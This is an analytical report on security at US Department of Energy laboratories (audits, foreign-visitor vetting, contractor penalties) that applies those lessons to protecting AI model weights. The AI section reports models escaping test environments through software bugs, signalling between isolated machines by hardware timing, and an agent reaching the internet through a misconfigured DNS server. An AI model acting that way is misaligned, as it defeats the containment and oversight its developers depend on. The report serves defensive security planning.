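DOE fixed only 30 percent of the security recommendations that were open when the 2024 evaluation began. That percentage does not show how dangerous the weaknesses were. A site may have fixed the most serious flaws first, or closed several easy ones and left the worst open. To judge the remaining risk, a reader needs to know the severity and age of the open findings. A finding that returns year after year deserves more weight than a change in the total.

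The inspector general's published figures for the recommendations still open after fiscal year 2023 are 67, 65 and 63, depending on the report and the page, so small changes in the total may not be meaningful.

A category can have no findings and still be insecure. The auditors made no recommendations on supply-chain risk in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, but three of the six sites they rated in 2024 received the lowest possible score for ensuring that outside suppliers met security requirements. Both can be true because the ratings and the recommendations came from partly separate work.

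Auditors have to check a laboratory's accounts to confirm that it removes those of former employees, because a written policy shows only that it intends to. Similarly, repeating the original test gives better evidence that a finding marked "closed" has been fixed than accepting a letter from management does.

DOE could make its audits more useful to outsiders without helping intruders. A year after each laboratory's test, it could publish the percentage of computers that had been missing a fix released more than 30 days before the test. By then the laboratory should have fixed those flaws. If any remained that made publication unsafe, fixing them would be more urgent than avoiding bad publicity.

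## Securing laboratories that host foreign visitors and are run by contractors

A laboratory that fixed every audit finding would still have to let outsiders in, because much of its research depends on visiting scientists and remote users, many of them foreign. Its security staff also work for a contractor, which the government influences mainly through the fee it pays and its power to replace the contractor.

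### How a foreign national gets access

The Department of Energy (DOE) sets out its current rules in *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that covers remote logins as well as visits. The strictest rules apply to nationals of state sponsors of terrorism and of "countries of risk", such as China, and milder ones to nationals of other countries on DOE's list of sensitive countries. A foreigner counts as a national of a country if they were born there, hold its citizenship or work for an organisation based there. If this links someone to several countries, the rules for the most restricted country apply.

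Suppose a physicist who was born in China and now teaches in Canada wants to spend a year at Oak Ridge. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Her host, a laboratory employee who understands the work, submits a request. It gives the information and areas she will use, the reason, the DOE programme that benefits, and the dates.
2. She completes a background questionnaire. A researcher from a less restricted country would instead provide a CV listing every job since the age of 18.
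3. The laboratory compares her subject with DOE's list of restricted technologies. If the subject is on it, DOE's local office must agree to continue, counterintelligence staff vet her more closely, and an under secretary decides.
4. DOE asks other government agencies whether they hold any information about her. This is called an indices check. DOE advises allowing 45 days for it, and the result is valid for two years.
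5. A US citizen with authority to approve the request, often the laboratory's director or a delegate, makes the decision and records it in a national database. Her approval can last up to two years.

The rules are lighter at user facilities, which are machines and instruments that outside scientists apply to use, including the Frontier and Aurora supercomputers. Researchers with a user agreement skip the third step, even if they come from a country of risk. Those from other sensitive countries may start work before the indices check is complete, so someone could run calculations for weeks before DOE learns of a problem. This exemption is harder to defend for supercomputers than for most scientific instruments, because supercomputers can be used for almost any subject, including restricted ones.

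If a laboratory learns something worrying about a person who already has access, it has 30 days to decide whether to suspend, revoke or continue that access. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to make a final decision. A thief needs much less time, so a laboratory would be wise to freeze the person's network account on the first day and investigate afterwards.

### The collaborative enclave at Los Alamos

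After approving a foreign national, a laboratory still has to decide what that person's account can reach. As of May 2008, Los Alamos had given 688 foreign nationals from 64 countries access to its protected unclassified network, according to GAO. Of these, 301 (44 percent) came from sensitive countries, including about 150 from China. They were visitors, postdoctoral researchers and permanent staff. A "significant number" of those from sensitive countries could also log in remotely.

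DOE's inspectors and NNSA's local office had already criticised the arrangement. The laboratory's only risk assessment specific to foreign nationals covered how their work would benefit their home country. Its cybersecurity manager could not reliably tell which foreign nationals were on the network. The laboratory had added ten firewalls, but these could not contain the foreign users who were "scattered across" the network.

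Officials disagreed about how much network access foreign nationals should have. The laboratory's former security chief told GAO that having them on the network at all was a "bad idea", and an NNSA security official thought they should work in a tightly controlled environment with rare exceptions. Other laboratory officials called access "a given", because foreign employees could not do their jobs without it and some had skills that were hard to find in the United States.

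Los Alamos responded by moving foreign nationals and their computers to a separate network, the Open Collaborative Enclave. The name suggests that the enclave is all or part of the Turquoise network, which outside partners use. According to GAO, foreign nationals can still log in remotely, but only to the enclave and only with specific approval. Any foreign national who needs administrative rights must get separate approval every year.

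An enclave also limits the damage if an intruder steals an honest scientist's password or infects their laptop, which can happen to visitors of any nationality. Lobsenz, a trade journalist, reports that DOE's inspector general was concerned about an NNSA laboratory that let researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops. A rule based on nationality would not stop an infected laptop from one of those countries, but an enclave would restrict what that laptop could reach.

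### Visitor numbers and new bans

Since April 2025, federal law has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The ban also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support naval reactors. The Energy Secretary or NNSA's administrator can waive it for an individual, but must certify to Congress that the visit is in the national security interest. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) described the measure shortly before Congress voted on it.

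According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the ban exempts international nuclear inspectors and lawful permanent residents of the United States. The part of DOE's order that sets out the ban mentions only an exemption for public areas, so staff who rely on the order alone could turn away someone the law allows in.

The ban depends on citizenship, while DOE's vetting also considers birthplace. If the physicist in the example had become a Canadian citizen and given up her Chinese citizenship, she could still visit Los Alamos after full vetting, provided she was not acting for China. It is less clear how the ban applies to a Chinese citizen who logs in from abroad, because the law is worded in terms of admitting people to facilities.

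Some members of Congress want to go further. The GATE Act, a bill from August 2026, would extend the restrictions to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). It would also revoke people's existing access unless they received a waiver. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee had proposed a similar ban in 2024.

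Supporters of these bills cite large numbers of visitors. Some of the most recent figures come from a letter that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee sent to the Energy Secretary in June 2026 (Office of Senator Lee, 2026).

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | About 40,000, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia | Foreign citizens given access to laboratories, information or technology | AIP |
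| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 Chinese, 1,608 Russian and 304 Iranian | Apparently visits, so one person may count several times | Washington Free Beacon |
| Fiscal year 2025 | About 1,900 | Short visits by Chinese nationals | Office of Senator Lee |
| Fiscal year 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments of Chinese nationals | Office of Senator Lee |
| Fiscal year 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals employed at laboratories | Office of Senator Lee |
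| Fiscal year 2025 | More than 5,000 | Occasions on which Chinese nationals used user facilities, on site or remotely | Office of Senator Lee |

The figures count different things, so they cannot show whether the number of Chinese visitors is rising or falling. Adding up the 2025 figures would also be misleading, because an employee may use a user facility many times.

### Spies or colleagues?

People who want tighter limits point out that Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. This is their best argument, because vetting cannot rule out that risk. An indices check may reveal past spying, but it cannot predict whether officials will later pressure a visitor's family.

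They also say the harm has already happened. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Lee said that former DOE researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles and submarines. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science laboratories from 2017 to 2021, testified that Chinese nationals employed at laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China to commercialise. He said that when he took office, DOE's rules allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time.

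Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, whose state is home to Los Alamos and Sandia, supported strong safeguards but stressed foreigners' contributions. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the atomic bomb, came from countries that the United States was fighting. Immigrants won 36 percent of the Nobel prizes in chemistry, medicine and physics that went to Americans between 1901 and 2023. That figure covers immigrants of every nationality, so it is weak evidence of the harm that a ban on four or five countries would do. More directly, Los Alamos told GAO that foreign postdoctoral researchers were its key source of technical staff.

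Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that a collaboration can bring a scientist money and prestige without benefiting the country that pays for the laboratory. But she also said that the government must protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity and keep investing in research, because the country "can't protect what we don't have".

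Wrongly suspecting people also does harm, since good scientists may go elsewhere. In 2026 GAO assessed five agencies' safeguards against discrimination when they review research grants for improper foreign influence. DOE had several levels of review and committed leaders, but did not use demographic data to check whether its decisions affected some groups more than others. The laboratories could benefit from running the same check on their visitor approvals.

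No network breach from Titan Rain in 2003 to the SharePoint attacks of 2025 is known to have come through a foreign visitor. At Oak Ridge in 2007, the intruders stole visitors' personal data. Keeping visitors out would not have stopped deceptive e-mail or a tampered software update. However, a visitor who copies files they are allowed to open leaves little in the logs to distinguish theft from work, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there were none. The losses Dabbar described mostly involve knowledge and inventions, which a person can take home without breaking into anything.

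Nobody has published an estimate of how many secrets a wider ban would protect or how much research it would prevent. The case for exclusion is strongest for restricted technologies and weakest for research that the laboratory will publish anyway. Extending the restricted-technology review to supercomputer users would therefore be a better first step than barring certain nationalities from all 17 laboratories. The review would slow some projects but let scientists from those countries keep doing open research.

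### Fees, fines and replacing the operator

The government has three main ways to pressure a managing contractor, and it used all of them at Los Alamos within about three years.

DOE can reduce the contractor's performance fee, as it did after disks were reported missing in 2004. The government reimburses most of the contractor's costs and pays the fee as a reward for running the laboratory. But DOE also assesses things other than security, so a contractor can do badly on security and still earn most of its fee.

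Fines can be larger than fee reductions. The July 2007 compliance order allowed fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day, so one 27-day violation at Los Alamos could have cost $2.7 million, as much as was set aside for a year's security performance. A fine also applies to a specific failure, whereas a fee reduction may reflect an overall judgement that managers can dispute.

The most drastic option is to replace the contractor. In June 2006, Los Alamos National Security took over Los Alamos from the University of California, which had run the laboratory since the 1940s. This was only a partial change, because the new company was a consortium of the university, Bechtel and two other firms. A new operator also inherits the old one's networks and, normally, most of its staff. Four months later, it came to light that a subcontractor's employee had stolen classified documents. The employee's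 project had begun under the university, so the theft does not show that the new operator was worse, but the change of operator had left USB ports open.

### Who accepts the risk, and who pays to reduce it

When a laboratory leaves a weakness unfixed, someone has to accept the risk. If that person works for the contractor, the contractor avoids the work of fixing it, while the government bears most of the loss if secrets leak. The former security chief at Los Alamos told GAO that the laboratory was willing to accept the risk of not checking every car that entered the site. DOE's inspectors found that NNSA's local office had not done its part in managing and accepting the risks to the unclassified network.

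NNSA later made a federal official at each of its laboratories responsible for both judging risks and approving security budgets. Combining the two is sensible, because an official who refuses to fund a repair must also accept the risk of leaving the weakness in place. For foreign visitors, DOE's order lets the local federal manager delegate approvals to a laboratory's director, who is then accountable for them. Dabbar instead wanted an under secretary to personally approve everyone from a country of risk. That would make responsibility clear, but one official could hardly study thousands of requests a year.

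Los Alamos and NNSA also argued about money. The laboratory's spending on security for its unclassified network rose from $2.3 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $11.5 million in 2005, then fell and partly recovered to $9.1 million in 2007. In September 2006, the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned NNSA that planned cuts would expose the laboratories to unacceptable risk. For fiscal year 2008, Los Alamos wanted about $1 million more than the $7.7 million NNSA allocated.

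NNSA's chief information officer replied that the laboratory had not justified its requests. Earlier budgets had sorted spending into "minimal", "effective" and "essential" levels, which NNSA did not use, and were not based on a proper assessment of threats. The laboratory's warnings were also very broad. It said, for example, that users might go without security training, but the auditors found its training programme effective. However, NNSA's own local office had analysed the shortfall and listed serious consequences, including weaker firewalls and slower follow-up after break-ins.

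GAO concluded that neither side had a satisfactory way to work out what the network needed. The disputed $1 million was about 0.05 percent of the laboratory's roughly $2 billion annual budget, so Los Alamos might have found the money elsewhere if its managers had considered the need urgent. At the maximum daily rate, the fine for one violation would reach the same amount in only ten days.

GAO recommended that NNSA link security budgets to risks and explain why it refuses requests. According to GAO, NNSA's administrator agreed but wrote that needs "always exceed funding available" and that NNSA could tell contractors little about its decisions until the President published his budget. A laboratory could therefore wait months to learn why NNSA had rejected a request.

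DOE is trying to reduce the number of rules its contractors must follow. In August 2026, it announced simpler operating directives for the laboratories, which it said would remove "unnecessary barriers" while keeping rigorous security standards (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). Fewer rules could free security staff from paperwork, but would also make it more important to know who accepts each remaining risk.

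### Did penalties improve security?

The threat of fines seems to have sped up security work at Los Alamos. In August 2007, a month after the compliance order, the laboratory was late on 26 of the 63 steps it had planned in response to an earlier inspection. By September it was late on 11, but it had not yet submitted evidence that the newly completed steps had worked. In January 2009 NNSA's administrator reported that 64 percent of the overdue repairs were finished and that none of the rest were behind schedule, though a laboratory can also get back on schedule by postponing its deadlines.

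NNSA's local office confirmed in December 2008 that the laboratory had completed the order. But GAO was testing the classified network at the time and still found many weaknesses the laboratory had missed. So the fines probably led the laboratory to make the listed repairs without giving it a reliable way to find other problems.

There is little evidence on whether penalties discouraged reporting. DOE sites were already failing to report many attacks before the 2007 order, so its fines did not create the problem, and no public figures show whether reporting got worse afterwards. But penalties do give contractors an incentive to hide breaches. For example, if a contractor loses $1 million in fees for each breach DOE learns about, and a quarter of hidden breaches are later discovered, hiding a breach costs the contractor $250,000 on average. To make reporting cheaper, DOE would have to raise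 the penalty for a hidden breach above $4 million, or keep it at $1 million and cut the penalty for a promptly reported breach to less than $250,000.

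## Applying the laboratories' experience to organisations that train AI models

Companies that train advanced AI models share many of the laboratories' problems. They run supercomputers, their scientists use the same desktop computers for e-mail and for logging in to those supercomputers, and foreign states want to copy their work. The most valuable target is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The laboratories now also have advanced AI models to protect.

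### AI models on the laboratories' machines

Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. The researchers planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos' director was Thom Mason, who had led Oak Ridge during its breaches of 2007 and 2011.

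A classified network can't reach OpenAI's servers over the internet, so it must hold a copy of the model's weights. OpenAI is therefore a supplier to the laboratory, as SolarWinds was. An intruder who altered the weights at OpenAI might get a tampered model onto a classified machine without attacking Los Alamos. The model would have trouble sending secrets out of the network, but it could still give wrong answers about plutonium.

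The government wants to go much further. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), President Trump ordered DOE to build a single platform out of the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train AI models for science and to create AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Its first year produced 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for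 Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion.

Trump's order sets general security requirements. The platform must follow the rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside partners must meet "uniform and stringent" standards before they use its data, models or computers, and DOE must vet every user to the "highest standards", but the order leaves DOE to define those standards. The order also requires a yearly report to the President on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and results, but the required topics do not include breaches or security tests.

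A unified platform also conflicts with the laboratories' practice of keeping networks apart. A model trained on many federal datasets may easily combine harmless facts into sensitive ones, and officials could miss this risk if they clear each dataset separately.

### Tiers for models that are meant to leave

A weapons laboratory sorts its data into open, protected and classified tiers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a similar scheme for the company's models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the scheme's three stages. During research, a model trains and runs in isolation. In the second stage, employees use it for their ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. In the third, the company offers it to the public.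 A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage.

A tier with its own machines and boundary would also work well for AI companies. But secrets at Livermore normally stay on the classified side permanently, whereas a company trains a model in order to release it. The company can isolate the model as strictly as a laboratory would only until customers start using it, because the weights then have to be on machines that answer requests from the internet.

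Companies find complete isolation difficult even in training. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web, but the company said some monitoring and testing still needed outside connections. Anthropic, a rival, has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

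Livermore's one-way link would suit offline training. A company could bring in web pages, software fixes and new data through such a link, and nothing could leave by the same path. Livermore's procedure for sending files out would not work for model weights, because its reviewers reject anything a person can't read, and the weights are a trillion numbers. A company would instead have to approve one file for release, record its hash, and set the gateway to block every other large file.

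An AI company also has to contain its own software, a problem the laboratories did not face when they were defending their networks against intruders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into outside systems they were not meant to reach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later told its strongest models to try to escape from their restricted environments. Kitson reports that some escaped through software bugs, and that others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. A firewall does not stop the second method, so a laboratory that lets agents run on its supercomputers will need new defences.

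### Separate logins

The lesson from Pacific Northwest and Jefferson, that a boundary is weak if both sides share a login system, applies almost unchanged to an AI company. An intruder who controls the office login system should not be able to create an account that works on the training computers. A separate login system is also cheap compared with the computers it protects.

OpenAI has done some of this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing "standing privileges", meaning permissions that stay on all the time. It designed its network controls so that an intruder who takes over one job or service does not automatically gain access to the internet or to other internal networks. It did not disclose whether its offices and research computers use separate login systems.

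Agents make accounts harder to secure, because the laboratories' rules on administrator accounts are designed for people, who can carry a token and come to a desk to collect a new card. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If those agents shared one account, a flaw in one agent's environment could expose everything the others could reach. The company can avoid this by giving each job its own credentials that cover only the files the job needs and expire when it ends.

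If a company rents its computers, the cloud provider's administrators may also be able to reach them, a risk similar to the one at Pacific Northwest, where intruders got in through a partner's account. The company should therefore ask who at the provider can log in to the machines that hold its weights, and whether it would know if they did.

### How long it takes to steal a model

Model weights are much larger than most of the files that intruders have taken from laboratories, which gives defenders an advantage. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

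| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research notes or source code | 5 megabytes | 40 seconds | Less than a second | Less than a second |
| The upper limit Oak Ridge gave for its 2011 loss | 1 gigabyte | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | About a second |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

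A limit on outgoing traffic can therefore make a theft take months instead of minutes, and give staff time to notice it. The limit has to apply to the whole boundary, because if each computer may send 1 megabit a second, an intruder who controls a hundred of them can send 100 megabits a second. The intruder can also shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the transfer time from 93 days to about 46.

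A limit on how much data can leave a network does little to protect secrets that fit in a few megabytes, the amount that Oak Ridge's deputy director said intruders took in 2011. A few megabytes would hold the source code of a training program or notes on which experiments failed. A state that has its own computers might not need the weights if it had a good description of the training method. To protect these files, a company has to restrict who can open them.

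The limit also suits training computers better than those that serve customers. If a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second and about four bytes a token, the answers alone come to 1.6 gigabits a second. An intruder who hid the weights in an extra 1 percent of traffic could copy them out in less than six days, and staff might not notice so small a rise. It would be safer to send every answer through a separate gateway that has no access to the weights and accepts only text of a plausible length.

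Computers used for training also exchange weights with each other, sometimes between buildings or cities, and those links have to be fast. They have far fewer destinations than the links at an open laboratory, so it is practical to approve each destination individually.

### Four days and 35 seconds

In April 2011, Oak Ridge took four days to cut off its staff's internet access after noticing suspicious traffic. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company now uses to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't rely on each researcher remembering to write a stop function. If the system fails, the models stop.

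Oak Ridge's four days include the time its managers took to decide, whereas the 35 seconds begin only after a decision. A case from September 2026 took a length of time between these two. An agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS server, which translates website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (日本時事新聞 and Stan, 2026).

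OpenAI's policy at the time was stricter. In August it had announced that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If the September alert was top-priority, the job should have stopped in about 50 minutes. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent deciding whether to stop the job and how much was spent finding a way to do it. The new system would shorten only the time spent finding a way.

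The next table shows how much data could leave before each of these halts if an intruder used the whole connection.

| Time before the halt | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4.4 megabytes | 440 megabytes |
| 2.5 hours | 1.1 gigabytes | 110 gigabytes, a ninth of the model |
| 4 days | 43 gigabytes, about 4 percent of the model | 4.3 terabytes, or four copies of the model |

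If a company strictly limited outbound data, a thief would get only a small and probably useless part of the model even if the company took four days to respond. Without that limit, the company would have to respond within hours. But the research notes are only 4.4 megabytes, about as much data as Oak Ridge lost, so a halt that waits for a human decision would probably not save them.

Halting a model's output would also not stop a human intruder from copying the weights from a disk, since the model does not have to be running. To stop the intruder, a company needs to be able to cut the network connection as well. OpenAI's published figure does not cover cutting the connection.

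A company that already trains offline can disconnect its most important system and keep it running, as the accelerator's staff did at Oak Ridge. It can't disconnect its customers as easily, so it should decide in advance which links to cut first and who may order this outside working hours.

### Disks and drives

Unlike Los Alamos in the early 2000s, an AI company has fast networks throughout its data centres and little reason to use portable media, so it can forbid them. It should also disable or lock the ports on its computers, which Los Alamos had failed to do before the 2006 theft. These measures matter more if the company limits outbound network traffic, because a portable drive bypasses that limit. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy a 1-terabyte model in about half an hour.

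Bar codes and inventories help less with weights, because they protect individual objects, and copies of the weights may be in the memory of thousands of processors, in backups, and in the versions that a training program saves every few hours. An inventory is still useful for failed storage drives, which technicians remove and send away for repair or destruction. If the company encrypts its drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, a drive lost on the way is of little use to a thief.

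### Warnings between competitors

When a laboratory finds an intruder, DOE can warn the other sixteen, because it owns them all. AI companies have no common owner. A company that reports a breach reveals a weakness to its rivals and customers and risks a lawsuit. The laboratories failed to report many attacks even though they had no commercial rivals, so companies are probably more tempted to keep quiet.

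The technical part of the system transfers easily because companies, like laboratories, can exchange indicators without the history behind them. Companies can also share fixes. According to Kitson, OpenAI sent security fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, after the escape tests. Such fixes benefit anyone who runs the software, including competitors and the laboratories.

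OpenAI's disclosure policy also gives staff the kind of approved route that Shawn Carpenter lacked at Sandia. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee may propose an incident for publication, and that an internal safety group settles disagreements. But the group is part of the company, so an employee whose managers wanted to keep an incident quiet would need someone outside to appeal to.

### Who checks

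In their own policies, AI companies generally commit to weaker oversight than the yearly independent tests that the law requires at DOE. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, lists "both internal and external oversight mechanisms" among the things companies intend to set up.

Outside testers already examine how OpenAI's most capable models behave before release, but not whether someone could break into the network and copy them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run (training in which a model improves by trial and error). The company says it aspires to eventually turn these into safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

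The inspector general's practice of retesting repairs would work well at a company that trains AI models. Withholding names would be a poor fit because so few companies train the largest models that anonymous results would be useless or easy to trace to a particular company.

DOE can penalise a managing contractor by cutting its fee or replacing it, but nobody has that power over a private company. A company does have a stronger reason to pay for security, because its weights are its own property, whereas the warhead designs a contractor holds belong to the government. But this only justifies spending up to the value of the company's own loss, and a stolen model may do most of its harm to other people.

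### Should AI companies adopt laboratory-style security?

The laboratories' experience is relevant to organisations that train AI models mainly because of what the newest models can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone who stole its weights would have a supply of zero-days. OpenAI's misuse filters and checks on suspicious accounts would not apply to the stolen copy, because they run on the company's computers. Unlike a stolen password, which a laboratory can change in a minute, a copied model cannot be recalled.

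Some of the same intruders are also likely to target organisations that train AI models. The groups suspected in the laboratory breaches took visitor lists, project lists and spacecraft designs, so they would probably be interested in a model worth billions of dollars. OpenAI itself has asked governments to require AI developers, and firms that run models for others, to secure the systems they control (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

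OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that this will reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to enter the field. But this extra computing is for monitoring AI models for misbehaviour, which the laboratories never had to do. Separate administrator accounts, separate logins and locked ports would have helped most at Oak Ridge, Jefferson and Los Alamos, and these measures need almost no extra computing.

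OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. It acknowledged that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its own models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a good reason to prefer rules that bind all companies.

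The risk for a company is a halt like the Los Alamos stand-down of 2004. OpenAI's pauses were shorter and narrower. OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one by one and moved safety work to the new environments first. Much of the delay came from rebuilding systems already in use, so a company that separates its networks before an incident should lose less time.

Much of science depends on sharing, and DOE does not want to keep all its models secret. In August 2026 it began a programme to develop models for science whose weights anyone can download, according to DeepTech深科技's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). Keeping such weights secret before release would achieve little, but someone could still tamper with them, so DOE needs to control who can change the files and to publish a hash with the final version.

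Secrecy can also hide mistakes, and outsiders still cannot check on the flaws that GAO described only in its restricted report on Los Alamos. If AI companies were as secretive, independent researchers would find it harder to check safety claims. A company can protect a model's weights and still let outsiders test the model through a controlled connection, much as university physicists use Tuolumne without having free access to Livermore.

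The objections are therefore strongest against full isolation, which is expensive, slow and impossible for a model that customers use. They are weak against separate logins, a limit on all outgoing traffic, closed ports and a named person who may cut the connection. A company could adopt these measures for every model and reserve the more expensive ones for models such as Astra, whose theft would endanger other people.
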